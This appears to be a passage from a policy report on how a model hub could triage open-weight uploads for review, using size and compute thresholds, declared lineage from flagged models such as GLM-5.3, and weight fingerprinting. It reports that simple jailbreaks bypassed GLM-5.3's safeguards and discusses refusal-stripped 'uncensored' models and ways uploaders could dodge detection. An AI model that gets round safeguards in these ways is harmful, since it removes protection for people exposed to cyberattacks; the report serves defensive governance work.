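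Distillation weakens the link further, especially for parameter count. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes on text from one large teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B. In one condition the models learned from the teacher's answers alone, and in the other they also saw its reasoning. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 39.9% when trained on answers alone and 55.4% when trained with reasoning, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone. On multiple-choice questions, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning came within about 5 percentage points of the teacher, which has about 17 times as many parameters.

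In this experiment, a compute trigger would have been less misleading than a size trigger. Reasoning texts are 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them takes more compute. When Boizard and colleagues compared models with equal training compute, those trained on answers alone did at least as well in most cases. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which benefits the student but can't be inferred from the student's weights.

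These results come from general benchmarks, and most of the striking ones are in maths, which rewards reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model may not be able to store the detailed facts needed to guide someone through laboratory work. Small models may therefore lag further behind in biology than in maths, so for chatbots, a size trigger could work better in biology than these results suggest.

A high cut-off would miss many of the uploads that worry people now. A rule that required review only for models above 10 billion parameters would miss at least the 41% of 10a Labs' entries that have 3 to 8 billion. Most of those are probably too weak to matter, but a size trigger can't separate them from the rest.

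### Using a threshold as a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and ability is too unstable to base regulation on, and that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues partly agree, since they don't think a threshold can track a fixed level of ability over the years. But they would still use one to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and leave the Commission to designate risky models that fall below it. Ansari also considers compute thresholds useful for screening but insufficient as the only basis for regulation.

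Some arguments for using training compute as a trigger apply better to regulators than to hubs. Regulators value compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A hub receives a finished model and could run a quick benchmark instead. But each test costs roughly $500 per model, so the hub couldn't run one on 2,500 uploads a day. Checking parameter count costs almost nothing, so a hub can use it to help decide which models to benchmark.

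A hub looking for a fixed level of dangerous capability has a different aim from the law, so it should set its own compute threshold and lower it as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues, by contrast, recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a hub's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after a year. The lower threshold would also cover old models that used their compute less efficiently and are weaker than new ones trained with the same amount. The hub could avoid this by applying each new threshold only to models that first appeared after a certain date.

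The number of models above a compute threshold determines how much review work the threshold creates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP as of May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Most of the 33 are proprietary, but a few are downloadable, including Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. The first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

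All these totals will have grown, but forecasts of how fast vary widely. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

The counts also leave out fine-tunes, which is why they are so small compared with the 3 million models on Hugging Face. A hub could probably afford to review every large new base model. If one specialist had spent 20 business days reviewing each of the 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, at $1,600 a day, staff would have cost about $10 million in total. That is a lot for a hub, but the spending would have been spread over several years as the models appeared, and the hub would not have had to review the many models that were never available for download.

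### How easily an uploader could avoid each trigger

An uploader can't understate a model's parameter count by declaring a smaller number, because a hub can ignore any total declared in the file header and add up the tensor shapes itself. To get under a size cut-off, the uploader would have to shrink the model, which usually makes it somewhat less capable, or split or repackage it so that ordinary software no longer loads it. Splitting or repackaging makes the model less useful to most people and leaves traces, such as missing layers, weights that don't match the configuration file, or a format the hub can't read. A hub could treat any of these as a reason to look more closely.

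An uploader can easily give a false figure for training compute, and a hub can only judge whether it is plausible. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require two estimates, one from the parameters and tokens and one from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. They would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer who invents two matching sets of figures would pass this check. Regulators might be able to check the figures against cloud computing companies' records, but a hub has no right to see those records.

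A hub can also check declared compute against benchmark scores, since a model that scores far better than its declared compute suggests may have used more. But Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are rough. Its method gave 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2, and Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models. An honest developer of a distilled model could easily appear to have underreported compute. Once a hub has run the benchmarks, the scores are more useful as direct evidence of ability than as a test of the uploader's honesty.

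The hub should treat high declared training compute as a good reason to review a new base model, because uploaders have little to gain from exaggerating the figure. It should not exempt a model that is large enough to be flagged for its parameter count just because the declared compute is low or missing.

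## Declared descent from a flagged base model

For a derivative, a hub can look up the parent instead of relying on size or training compute. It would keep a list of flagged base models. When someone uploads a model, the hub reads the `base_model` field and checks whether the named parent is on the list. If it isn't, the hub checks the parent's own parent, and continues until it finds a listed model or runs out of records. This takes only a few database lookups.

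No hub has published a list of flagged base models, so the rules suggested here for running one are untested. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good example because several organisations tested it soon after its release and people quickly uploaded altered versions.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. During training, Z.ai rewarded the new model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning a known flaw into a working attack, was more than double GLM-5.2's. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity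 risk.

According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations, scored 78.0%. The two scored almost the same on CyberGym (84.5% and 83.8%), which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real.

In September, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In one test using known web browser flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the difference is well within chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted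 defenders because of its ability to build such exploits.

The study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed, Stokel-Walker reports. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the safeguards gave little protection even before they were removed.

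Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but government testers reached similar conclusions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

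By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Still, the lack of known attacks is a reasonable argument against a ban. It is a weaker argument against a flagged list, because the hub only looks more closely at a listed model's derivatives.

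### Adding a model to the list

The best evidence for listing a model would be the hub's own capability review, run with refusals disabled. Reviews by government institutes are a good substitute and now appear fairly often. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a study of another open model.

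But official results usually come out after the weights are released. Twenty-two days after GLM-5.2's release, CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by early September, but CAISI published its findings on 17 September and Japan's institute on 30 October. A hub that waited for official results would have missed the derivatives uploaded in the first weeks.

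A hub could avoid the delay by listing a model provisionally based on the developer's own scores. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's cybersecurity results in August, before releasing the weights. Developers like to publish high scores, so a hub can usually treat a high score on a dangerous task as a reason to act. A missing score is not a reason to leave a model off the list. The provisional entry could lapse after, say, 60 days unless independent testing supported it.

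Each entry should list the ability that caused concern. The evidence on GLM-5.3 is about cyberattacks, so it gives a hub no reason to test the model's derivatives for biology. The entry should also list the test used, since GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them.

The list should include some models that fall just short of the hub's threshold. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Further training on the same base then produced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. If a hub had left GLM-5.2 off the list because it seemed slightly too weak to matter, it could have missed GLM-5.3 when checking declared descent.

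Even listing GLM-5.2 might not have been enough. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 separately from a common base, a rule that follows links from parent to child would miss GLM-5.3. A hub can catch such models by also listing the common base and by reviewing each new release from a listed model's developer as a new base model.

The hub could let anyone propose a model for flagging, provided they submit test results that it can check. Many of the people best able to test models have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic gains if customers distrust open models. Nvidia, Hugging Face's prospective owner, publishes open models. The hub should therefore publish its reasons for each entry and give the developer a chance to reply. A mistaken entry is fairly easy to correct, but until then it delays people who have made harmless derivatives.

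### Taking a model off the list

A model doesn't become less capable with age, so a hub with a fixed capability threshold would remove a model from its list of flagged base models only if better testing showed that the original judgement was wrong. The list would grow every year, and eventually most derivatives might descend from a flagged model.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, with a score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, people could download a model as strong as today's best closed models by the middle of 2027. A new derivative of GLM-5.3 would then add little to what attackers could already get.

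The hub could lower the priority of old entries instead of deleting them. Derivatives of a low-priority model would get a review only if another trigger also flagged them. The hub could make these changes once a year, again comparing entries with the best open model on a fixed date.

An entry should stay on the list even if the developer or the hub deletes the original model because, as UK AISI points out, people can still redistribute copies. Someone may upload a copy under a new name, and others may then declare it as the parent of their own models. The hub should therefore link each entry to the model's weights as well as its web address, and add known copies as it finds them.

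### How many generations to follow

The flag should apply to every generation of descendants, because abilities can survive several rounds of changes and each extra lookup takes almost no compute. Long family trees are common. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models in which some base models had tens of thousands of derivatives over several generations.

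Missing parent records are a bigger problem than distance from the listed model. If 60% of uploaders name the parent, and each decides independently, the hub can trace 60% of a listed model's children, 36% of its grandchildren (0.6 × 0.6) and about 22% of its great-grandchildren. The hub can limit further losses by recording each model's whole known ancestry at upload, so that if a model in the middle of the chain is later deleted, its descendants can still be traced.

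### Which derivatives need a fresh review

Reviewing every descendant of a popular model would be expensive. The Qwen family alone gains about 200 derivatives a day. If each review took a specialist one day, at $1,600 a day, reviewing them all would cost about $117 million a year in staff.

Models with their safeguards removed are also numerous. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. This was about 0.2% of the models on the site. 10a Labs had already counted more than 11,600 by March, including compressed copies. Its count was higher probably because it searched the pages of known producers and didn't rely on tags.

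Most of these uploads don't need a new review, because the parent's review already covers what they can do. They can inherit the hub's decision to host the parent normally, gate it or refuse it. If the hub has refused the parent, it can refuse the descendants too, unless an uploader shows that a particular one has lost the dangerous ability.

| Derivative of a reviewed model | What may have changed | Suggested treatment |
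|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | Nothing | Inherit the decision after checking that the files match |
| Quantised copy | Slightly weaker, but runs on cheaper hardware | Inherit the decision after checking that the weights nearly match |
| Version with refusals removed | Answers more requests, with most abilities intact | Inherit the decision if the parent's reviewers disabled refusals |
| Fine-tune on ordinary data | Usually little change in dangerous abilities | Run a quick benchmark, and review the model if it beats its parent |
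| Fine-tune on new dangerous data | Possibly a new skill | Fresh review |
| Developer's next release on the same base | Possibly a large gain, as with GLM-5.3 | Fresh review |

A hub needs to check declared copies because an uploader could label a fine-tune as a quantised copy. It can compare the upload's weight fingerprint, a short numerical summary of the weights, with the parent's.

A version with its refusals removed can inherit its parent's decision if the reviewers disabled the parent's refusals before testing it, because they have already measured what such a version can do. If they left the refusals on, the hub should retest the parent with them disabled, which would settle the decision for all the stripped versions.

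Versions with their safeguards removed still make misuse easier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models on a mass scale is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said the process just "turns a model into an answering machine". Both descriptions can be true, since removing refusals matters far more for GLM-5.3 than for a weak chatbot.

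Hugging Face's current approach gives less predictable results. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Another stripped version by the same person stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Its content policy covers models designed for attacks, so the advertising may have been the reason. If both versions had inherited the decision made for their base model, the hub would have treated them alike unless testing showed that one was more capable.

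Fine-tunes are harder to handle because a hub usually can't see what data went into them. The uploader may list the datasets, but nobody checks the list. Tang and colleagues mention an industry study in which some fine-tuned variants were 21 times more likely than their parents to produce toxic content. That is a change in behaviour, not ability, but it shows how much a fine-tune can differ from the model that reviewers tested.

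A quick benchmark in the area of concern would catch many of the fine-tunes that have become more capable. Suppose 60 of 200 daily derivatives are fine-tunes and the other 140 can inherit a decision. At $500 per test, benchmarking the 60 would cost about $11 million a year. If three a day clearly beat their parent and each got a one-day review, staff would cost another $1.8 million. The total is roughly a ninth of the cost of reviewing everything. But fine-tuning a model on one narrow procedure may not change its general score, so declared training on dangerous data should lead to a review whatever the benchmark result.

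### The EU's "similarly safe" rule

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable shortcut. A company that has fully assessed a model and found its risks acceptable can use it as a reference for later models. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer", the company can skip some of the assessment, including independent external evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no change in its design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

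A hub could copy the benchmark comparison, but the rest of the rule suits it less well. The code starts from a model with acceptable risks, whereas a flagged base model is on the list because it caused concern. A model that is "similarly safe" to GLM-5.3 is also similarly good at writing exploits, so it should be subject to any restrictions on GLM-5.3, not exempt from them. The rule also depends on the company knowing both models in detail, and a hub knows little about how a stranger made a fine-tune.

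The two approaches differ most on versions with refusals removed. Such a version fails the EU test because its safeguards are weaker than the reference model's. A hub that measures ability with refusals disabled doesn't need to review the same version again. The EU rule makes sense for a company that controls how people use its model and can keep the safeguards in place, but a hub can't do either once people have downloaded the weights.

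### When the field is blank

All of this depends on uploaders naming the parent model, which is optional. The Model Atlas study by Horwitz and colleagues (2025), cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), found that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. Horwitz and colleagues had to inspect the largest family trees by hand to fill in missing values.

Some of those models have no parent, so the share of derivatives with a blank field is probably lower than 60%. Blank fields still severely limit the trigger. If half the derivatives of listed models don't name their parent, the trigger can catch at most half of them, however good the list is.

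Leaving the base-model field blank is the easiest way to avoid the trigger, and the omission doesn't stand out because so many honest uploaders do the same. A hub can't treat every blank as suspicious, because 60% of the roughly 2,500 new models each day have one, and reviewing them all would add about 1,500 models a day to the queue.

Hugging Face has asked volunteers to propose missing entries by hand, but making the field mandatory would probably achieve more. The form could offer three answers: a named parent, "no parent" and "unknown". Without "unknown", people who upload files whose history they don't know would have to guess. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers of generative models and found that many were unsure who in a chain of developers should document what. A mandatory field would at least settle who has to name the parent.

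Uploaders do fill in some fields when they see a reason to. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, 85% had a stated licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Chae, Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how thoroughly its card covered governance, so a hub can't count on popularity to improve the records. They propose a "safety card" that would ask for more than `base_model` does, including any models that supplied synthetic training data.

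The main drawback of a mandatory field is inconvenience. Many people upload with scripts, which would stop working until the uploaders added an answer, and the records of the 3 million existing models would still have gaps. The hub could reduce the work by suggesting an answer from an adapter's configuration file or the licence. For example, GLM-5.3 has its own licence, listed on its Hugging Face page as "glm-5.3". An upload with that licence and no declared parent is very likely a derivative whose maker skipped the field.

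Uploaders could still lie in a mandatory field, but anyone hiding a model's origin would have to make a false statement, which would give the hub a clear reason to remove the model and check the account's other uploads. The hub could also test the answer. Very few people can afford to train a 700-billion-parameter model from scratch, so if an unknown account uploads one with GLM-5.3's architecture and answers "no parent", the hub should compare its weights with GLM-5.3's.

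## Detecting undeclared descent from the weights

When an uploader leaves the parent field blank, the model's weights usually still closely resemble the parent's, so a hub can check for descent using only the uploaded files. It computes a fingerprint of each upload's weights and compares it with stored fingerprints of its flagged base models. Current methods work well enough to pick out models for a closer look, but a match doesn't prove that a model was copied.

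### Why a fine-tune stays close to its parent

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. A huge number of weight settings would work about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the random start. Two developers who use the same architecture and data will therefore end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's trained weights and usually involves much less training, so most of the weights barely change.

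In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked how much the random starting weights matter. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only those weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and their main tests showed no sign of a relationship at any point.

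The simplest measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how far the two lists point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means their directions are unrelated.

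Suppose a parent has only three weights, (2, −1, 3). Its fine-tune has (2.1, −0.9, 2.9), and an independent model has (1, 3, 0.5).

Parent and fine-tune: (4.2 + 0.9 + 8.7) ÷ (3.74 × 3.69) ≈ 0.999

Parent and independent model: (2 − 3 + 1.5) ÷ (3.74 × 3.20) ≈ 0.04

The longer two lists of numbers are, the less likely they are to line up by chance. For two lists of n random numbers, the score is typically within about 1/√n of zero, which is about 0.0002 for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Trained weights are not completely random, so unrelated models score somewhat higher. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) measured 0.09 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independently trained model of the same shape, and 0.16 between Llama 3 and Mistral.

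### What each signal survives

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six fingerprinting methods, including its own. The table gives results for two of the older methods on models derived from Llama 2 7B. One takes the cosine similarity of the two models' weights. The other, REEF, runs both models on the same 200 texts and compares their activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text.

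| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Weight similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 0.533 | 0.995 |
| Trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.508 | 0.998 |
| Cut down to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.023 | 0.674 |
| Average for unrelated pairs in the same study | 0.034 | 0.728 |

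Light fine-tuning hardly affects weight similarity. Even after 700 billion tokens of further training, the score is still about 15 times the average for unrelated pairs. But the method fails on the cut-down model, because its remaining weights no longer line up position by position with the original's.

Thakur and Khoury distinguish descendants from unrelated models more clearly by removing a pattern that all trained models of this type share and comparing what is left. Two light fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same shape all scored below 0.001. A score of 0.336 on this measure is therefore strong evidence of descent, even though a higher score of 0.674 on REEF's measure is not evidence of it.

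Activation similarity holds up well under long training, but it is high for unrelated models too. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF would have wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs that Tang and colleagues tested. This is partly because the formula overestimates similarity when there are few texts and many activations. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and a standard correction reduced this to 0.001. But the correction didn't help much with real models. Seven unrelated ones still averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights.

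Training itself therefore seems to make models more alike inside, probably because they learn from similar text. *TokenPrint* (2026), which tests a token-based fingerprint, likewise reports that the group of model pairs with the highest average similarity had no parameters in common. Such methods may show that two models learned similar things, which is of some interest to a hub but is weak evidence of descent.

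Tang and colleagues propose a method that measures how strongly each layer changes the activations instead of comparing the activations themselves. In their own tests, it correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. A hub would have to run every uploaded model to use it.

Comparing the spread of the weights in each layer takes less compute. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculate the standard deviation of each layer's attention weights, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They measure the correlation between two models' curves, stretching the shorter one if the models differ in depth. The curve hardly changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, and it stayed similar when Alibaba converted a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model.

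The weakness is that a curve has only as many points as the model has layers, often a few dozen, and smooth curves can easily resemble each other by chance. Most pairs of different models in the study had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also don't guarantee the method works for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

Models can also be compared by the singular values of their weights. Any table of numbers can be broken down into separate patterns, and the singular values are the strengths of those patterns. Some rearrangements of the weights spoil a position-by-position comparison but leave the singular values unchanged. On their own, singular values have had mixed results in detecting descent. In Thakur and Khoury's test on small language models, a randomly chosen related pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair only 73% of the time, where guessing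 would give 50%.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) improved on Yoon and colleagues' score. It combines the singular values of each table into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and compares the resulting curves. On more than 110 pairs, this separated independent models from models in the same series more clearly than three older methods. But for weights that average about zero, as most do, this number is the spread multiplied by a constant. The improvement therefore probably comes mostly from including parts of each layer that Yoon and colleagues' score leaves out.

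| Signal | What it survives | Main weakness | Does the hub have to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | Fine-tuning, and long further training if the cut-off is low enough | Fails when someone removes or resizes layers | No |
| Spread of weights by layer | Long further training, conversion to a mixture of experts | Unrelated models can score high | No |
| Singular values | Fine-tuning, some rearrangements of the weights | Mixed results on their own | No |
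| Activations on shared inputs | Long further training, some removal of layers | Unrelated models often score high | Yes |

### Tests that give a p-value

A similarity score has no fixed meaning, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. A p-value is easier to interpret because it is the chance of seeing a match at least this strong if the two models were independent.

Zhu and colleagues' test gives exact p-values for models with the same architecture. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of computing units. For every unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two are in the same position. If one model descends from the other, most of these pairs will match in position. If the models are independent, positions match only by chance, and a standard formula gives the probability of any level of agreement. The test then combines the results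 from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All 69 had extremely small p-values, in many cases below 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta used for Llama 2. They found that even the plain distance between two models' weights, which earlier researchers had considered an unreliable guide to descent, worked once they compared each distance with what chance would produce for that pair.

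Such small p-values matter because a hub makes so many comparisons. If it checks 10,000 uploads a week against 37 base models, it makes 370,000 comparisons a week. With the common scientific cut-off of 0.05, about 18,500 of them would be false matches if all the models were independent. With a cut-off of one in a billion, the hub would expect about one false match every 50 years, as long as the test's assumptions hold.

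The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a version that runs the models and matches units by their activations. This version doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but on 141 independent pairs its results were distributed much as valid p-values would be. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

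Another way to get a p-value is to compare the suspect model's score with the scores of models known to be independent, as Thakur and Khoury do. But even if the suspect outscores all n reference models, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(n + 1). With seven reference models, that is 12.5%, however large the gap. Adding fine-tunes of those seven doesn't help, because a fine-tune is not independent of the model it came from. Rare architectures may not have enough independent models for this method to be very useful.

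An upload may also have several ancestors in the index, such as a base model and a fine-tune of it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a list of likely ancestors instead of a single best match. The procedure tests whether any candidate is unusually similar to the upload. If one is, it moves the closest candidate to the list and tests the rest again. When 50 candidates included two real ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The statistical guarantee limits how often the list omits a real ancestor, which suits triage, where a miss is usually worse than an extra name. The method compares the models' outputs, so it requires running them.

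### Telling parent from child

Most of these methods give the same score regardless of which model was derived from the other. A match between an upload and a flagged base model could therefore mean that the upload is the base model's child, parent or sibling. Upload dates are often enough to tell which, but people sometimes upload old models late or under new names.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out which of two models descends from the other. Suppose each model has only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and its two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the children are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1), with a cosine similarity of about 0.71. These directions are similar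 because moving from the first child to either model involves undoing the first child's training. The parent is therefore probably the model from which the directions to the other two are least similar.

The pattern was just as clear in 176 real language models from 16 families, where the average score was 0.02 measured from the parent and 0.55 measured from a child. The method, which needs only the weights, identified the parent in 95.3% of pairs with one extra model and in 99.4% with all available family members. Most errors occurred when two children had similar training or when one had changed much less than the other. Nearly half of all errors were in one family of very small models, SmolLM2-135M.

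The method was worse at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair). The correct answers came from Hugging Face's metadata, which can be wrong. For triage, it matters little whether an upload is a flagged model's child or its sibling, since either may share the ability that caused concern. Knowing which model descends from the other matters more when a hub decides which to review first, or when two uploaders accuse each other of copying.

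### A working scanner

The tool modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, is close to what a hub would need. It reads the file headers to locate each table of weights, then fetches only 32 short blocks of numbers from each of the main tables. The positions of the blocks depend only on the table's size, role and layer, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

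The fingerprint is about 1.5 MB. The tool compares it with a stored index of 37 base models using four signals: cosine similarity, spread by layer, singular values, and small scaling tables that it can read in full. A simple statistical model turns these into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to just below 0.90 suggestive. If it can't compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so a missing signal doesn't count as evidence of descent.

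Cost is no reason to leave the scan out. At 10,000 uploads a week, scanning takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which two machines running continuously could just finish in a week. At Hugging Face's recent net growth of about 2,500 models a day, the hub would need three or four machines. Scanning the 3 million models already on the site would take about 100,000 machine-hours, or six weeks on 100 machines. Larger models would take longer because they have more tables to sample, but a hub would save time by reading from its own storage instead of over the internet.

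The index is a bigger limitation, because the tool can recognise only descendants of models in the index. A hub would need to add a fingerprint of each flagged base model on the day it joins the list. The tool also cannot read some file formats, including pickle, the only format in which some older models store their weights. Four of the 41 base models that Bin Adil and Aamir wanted to index are missing for this reason.

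### How far to trust the benchmark

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parent. They scored 13 of them against eight possible parents, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. It also gave no false matches in 107 pairs of unrelated models. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66.

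They left the other two models out of the score because they expected the tool to give no verdict on them. One was SOLAR, which its makers had extended from 32 to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match. The other was a compressed copy in a format that the tool can't fully read. A hub would count both as misses, so 13 out of 15 (87%) is a fairer estimate of sensitivity. The 13 correct answers are also a small sample. If the true success rate were 79%, 13 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

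This would still be a large improvement over relying on declared parents alone. If half of a flagged model's derivatives name their parent and the scan recognises 87% of the rest, the hub would catch about 93% of the derivatives instead of 50%.

The benchmark found no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, but this can't rule out a false-match rate of nearly 2.8% per pair. If unrelated pairs match falsely at a rate p, the chance of seeing no false matches in 107 independent pairs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.8%. The real limit is probably higher, because the 107 pairs reuse the same few models and are not independent.

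A hub compares each upload with many base models, and every comparison is another opportunity for a false match. At 2.8% per pair and 37 bases, the share of unrelated uploads with at least one false match would be:

1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁷ ≈ 65%

If 65% of unrelated uploads falsely matched at least one of the 37 bases, 10,000 such uploads would produce 6,500 false alarms. The actual number is probably far lower, because no unrelated pair in the benchmark came near the 0.90 cut-off. The tool also skips layer-by-layer comparisons between models with different numbers of layers. If only five of the 37 bases have the same number of layers as the upload, the same calculation gives a rate of 13%. But the benchmark is too small to establish whether a hub could handle the number of false alarms. To show that no more than 1% of unrelated uploads falsely match any of the 37 bases, testers would need about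 11,000 independent pairs with no false matches.

A second test of a different kind would reduce the risk. While preparing their study, Li and colleagues used an existing method that compares models' outputs on the same prompts. It gave one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs and recognised 146 of 160 true descendants. Running it on every upload would be expensive, but a hub could run it only on models that the weight scan matches. If the two tests' errors were independent, the second would reduce even 6,500 false alarms to about three. It would also miss about 9% of true descendants, so if it finds no match, the hub should lower the model's priority but not assume the weight scan was wrong.

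Bin Adil and Aamir set a high cut-off because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make. For a hub using it for triage, a miss is worse, because it could let a dangerous model through without review, while a false match only leads to a further check. It would therefore make sense for the hub to send models in the suggestive range, from 0.50 to 0.90, to the second test as well. This would have sent at least one of the 107 unrelated pairs forward, which is little extra work.

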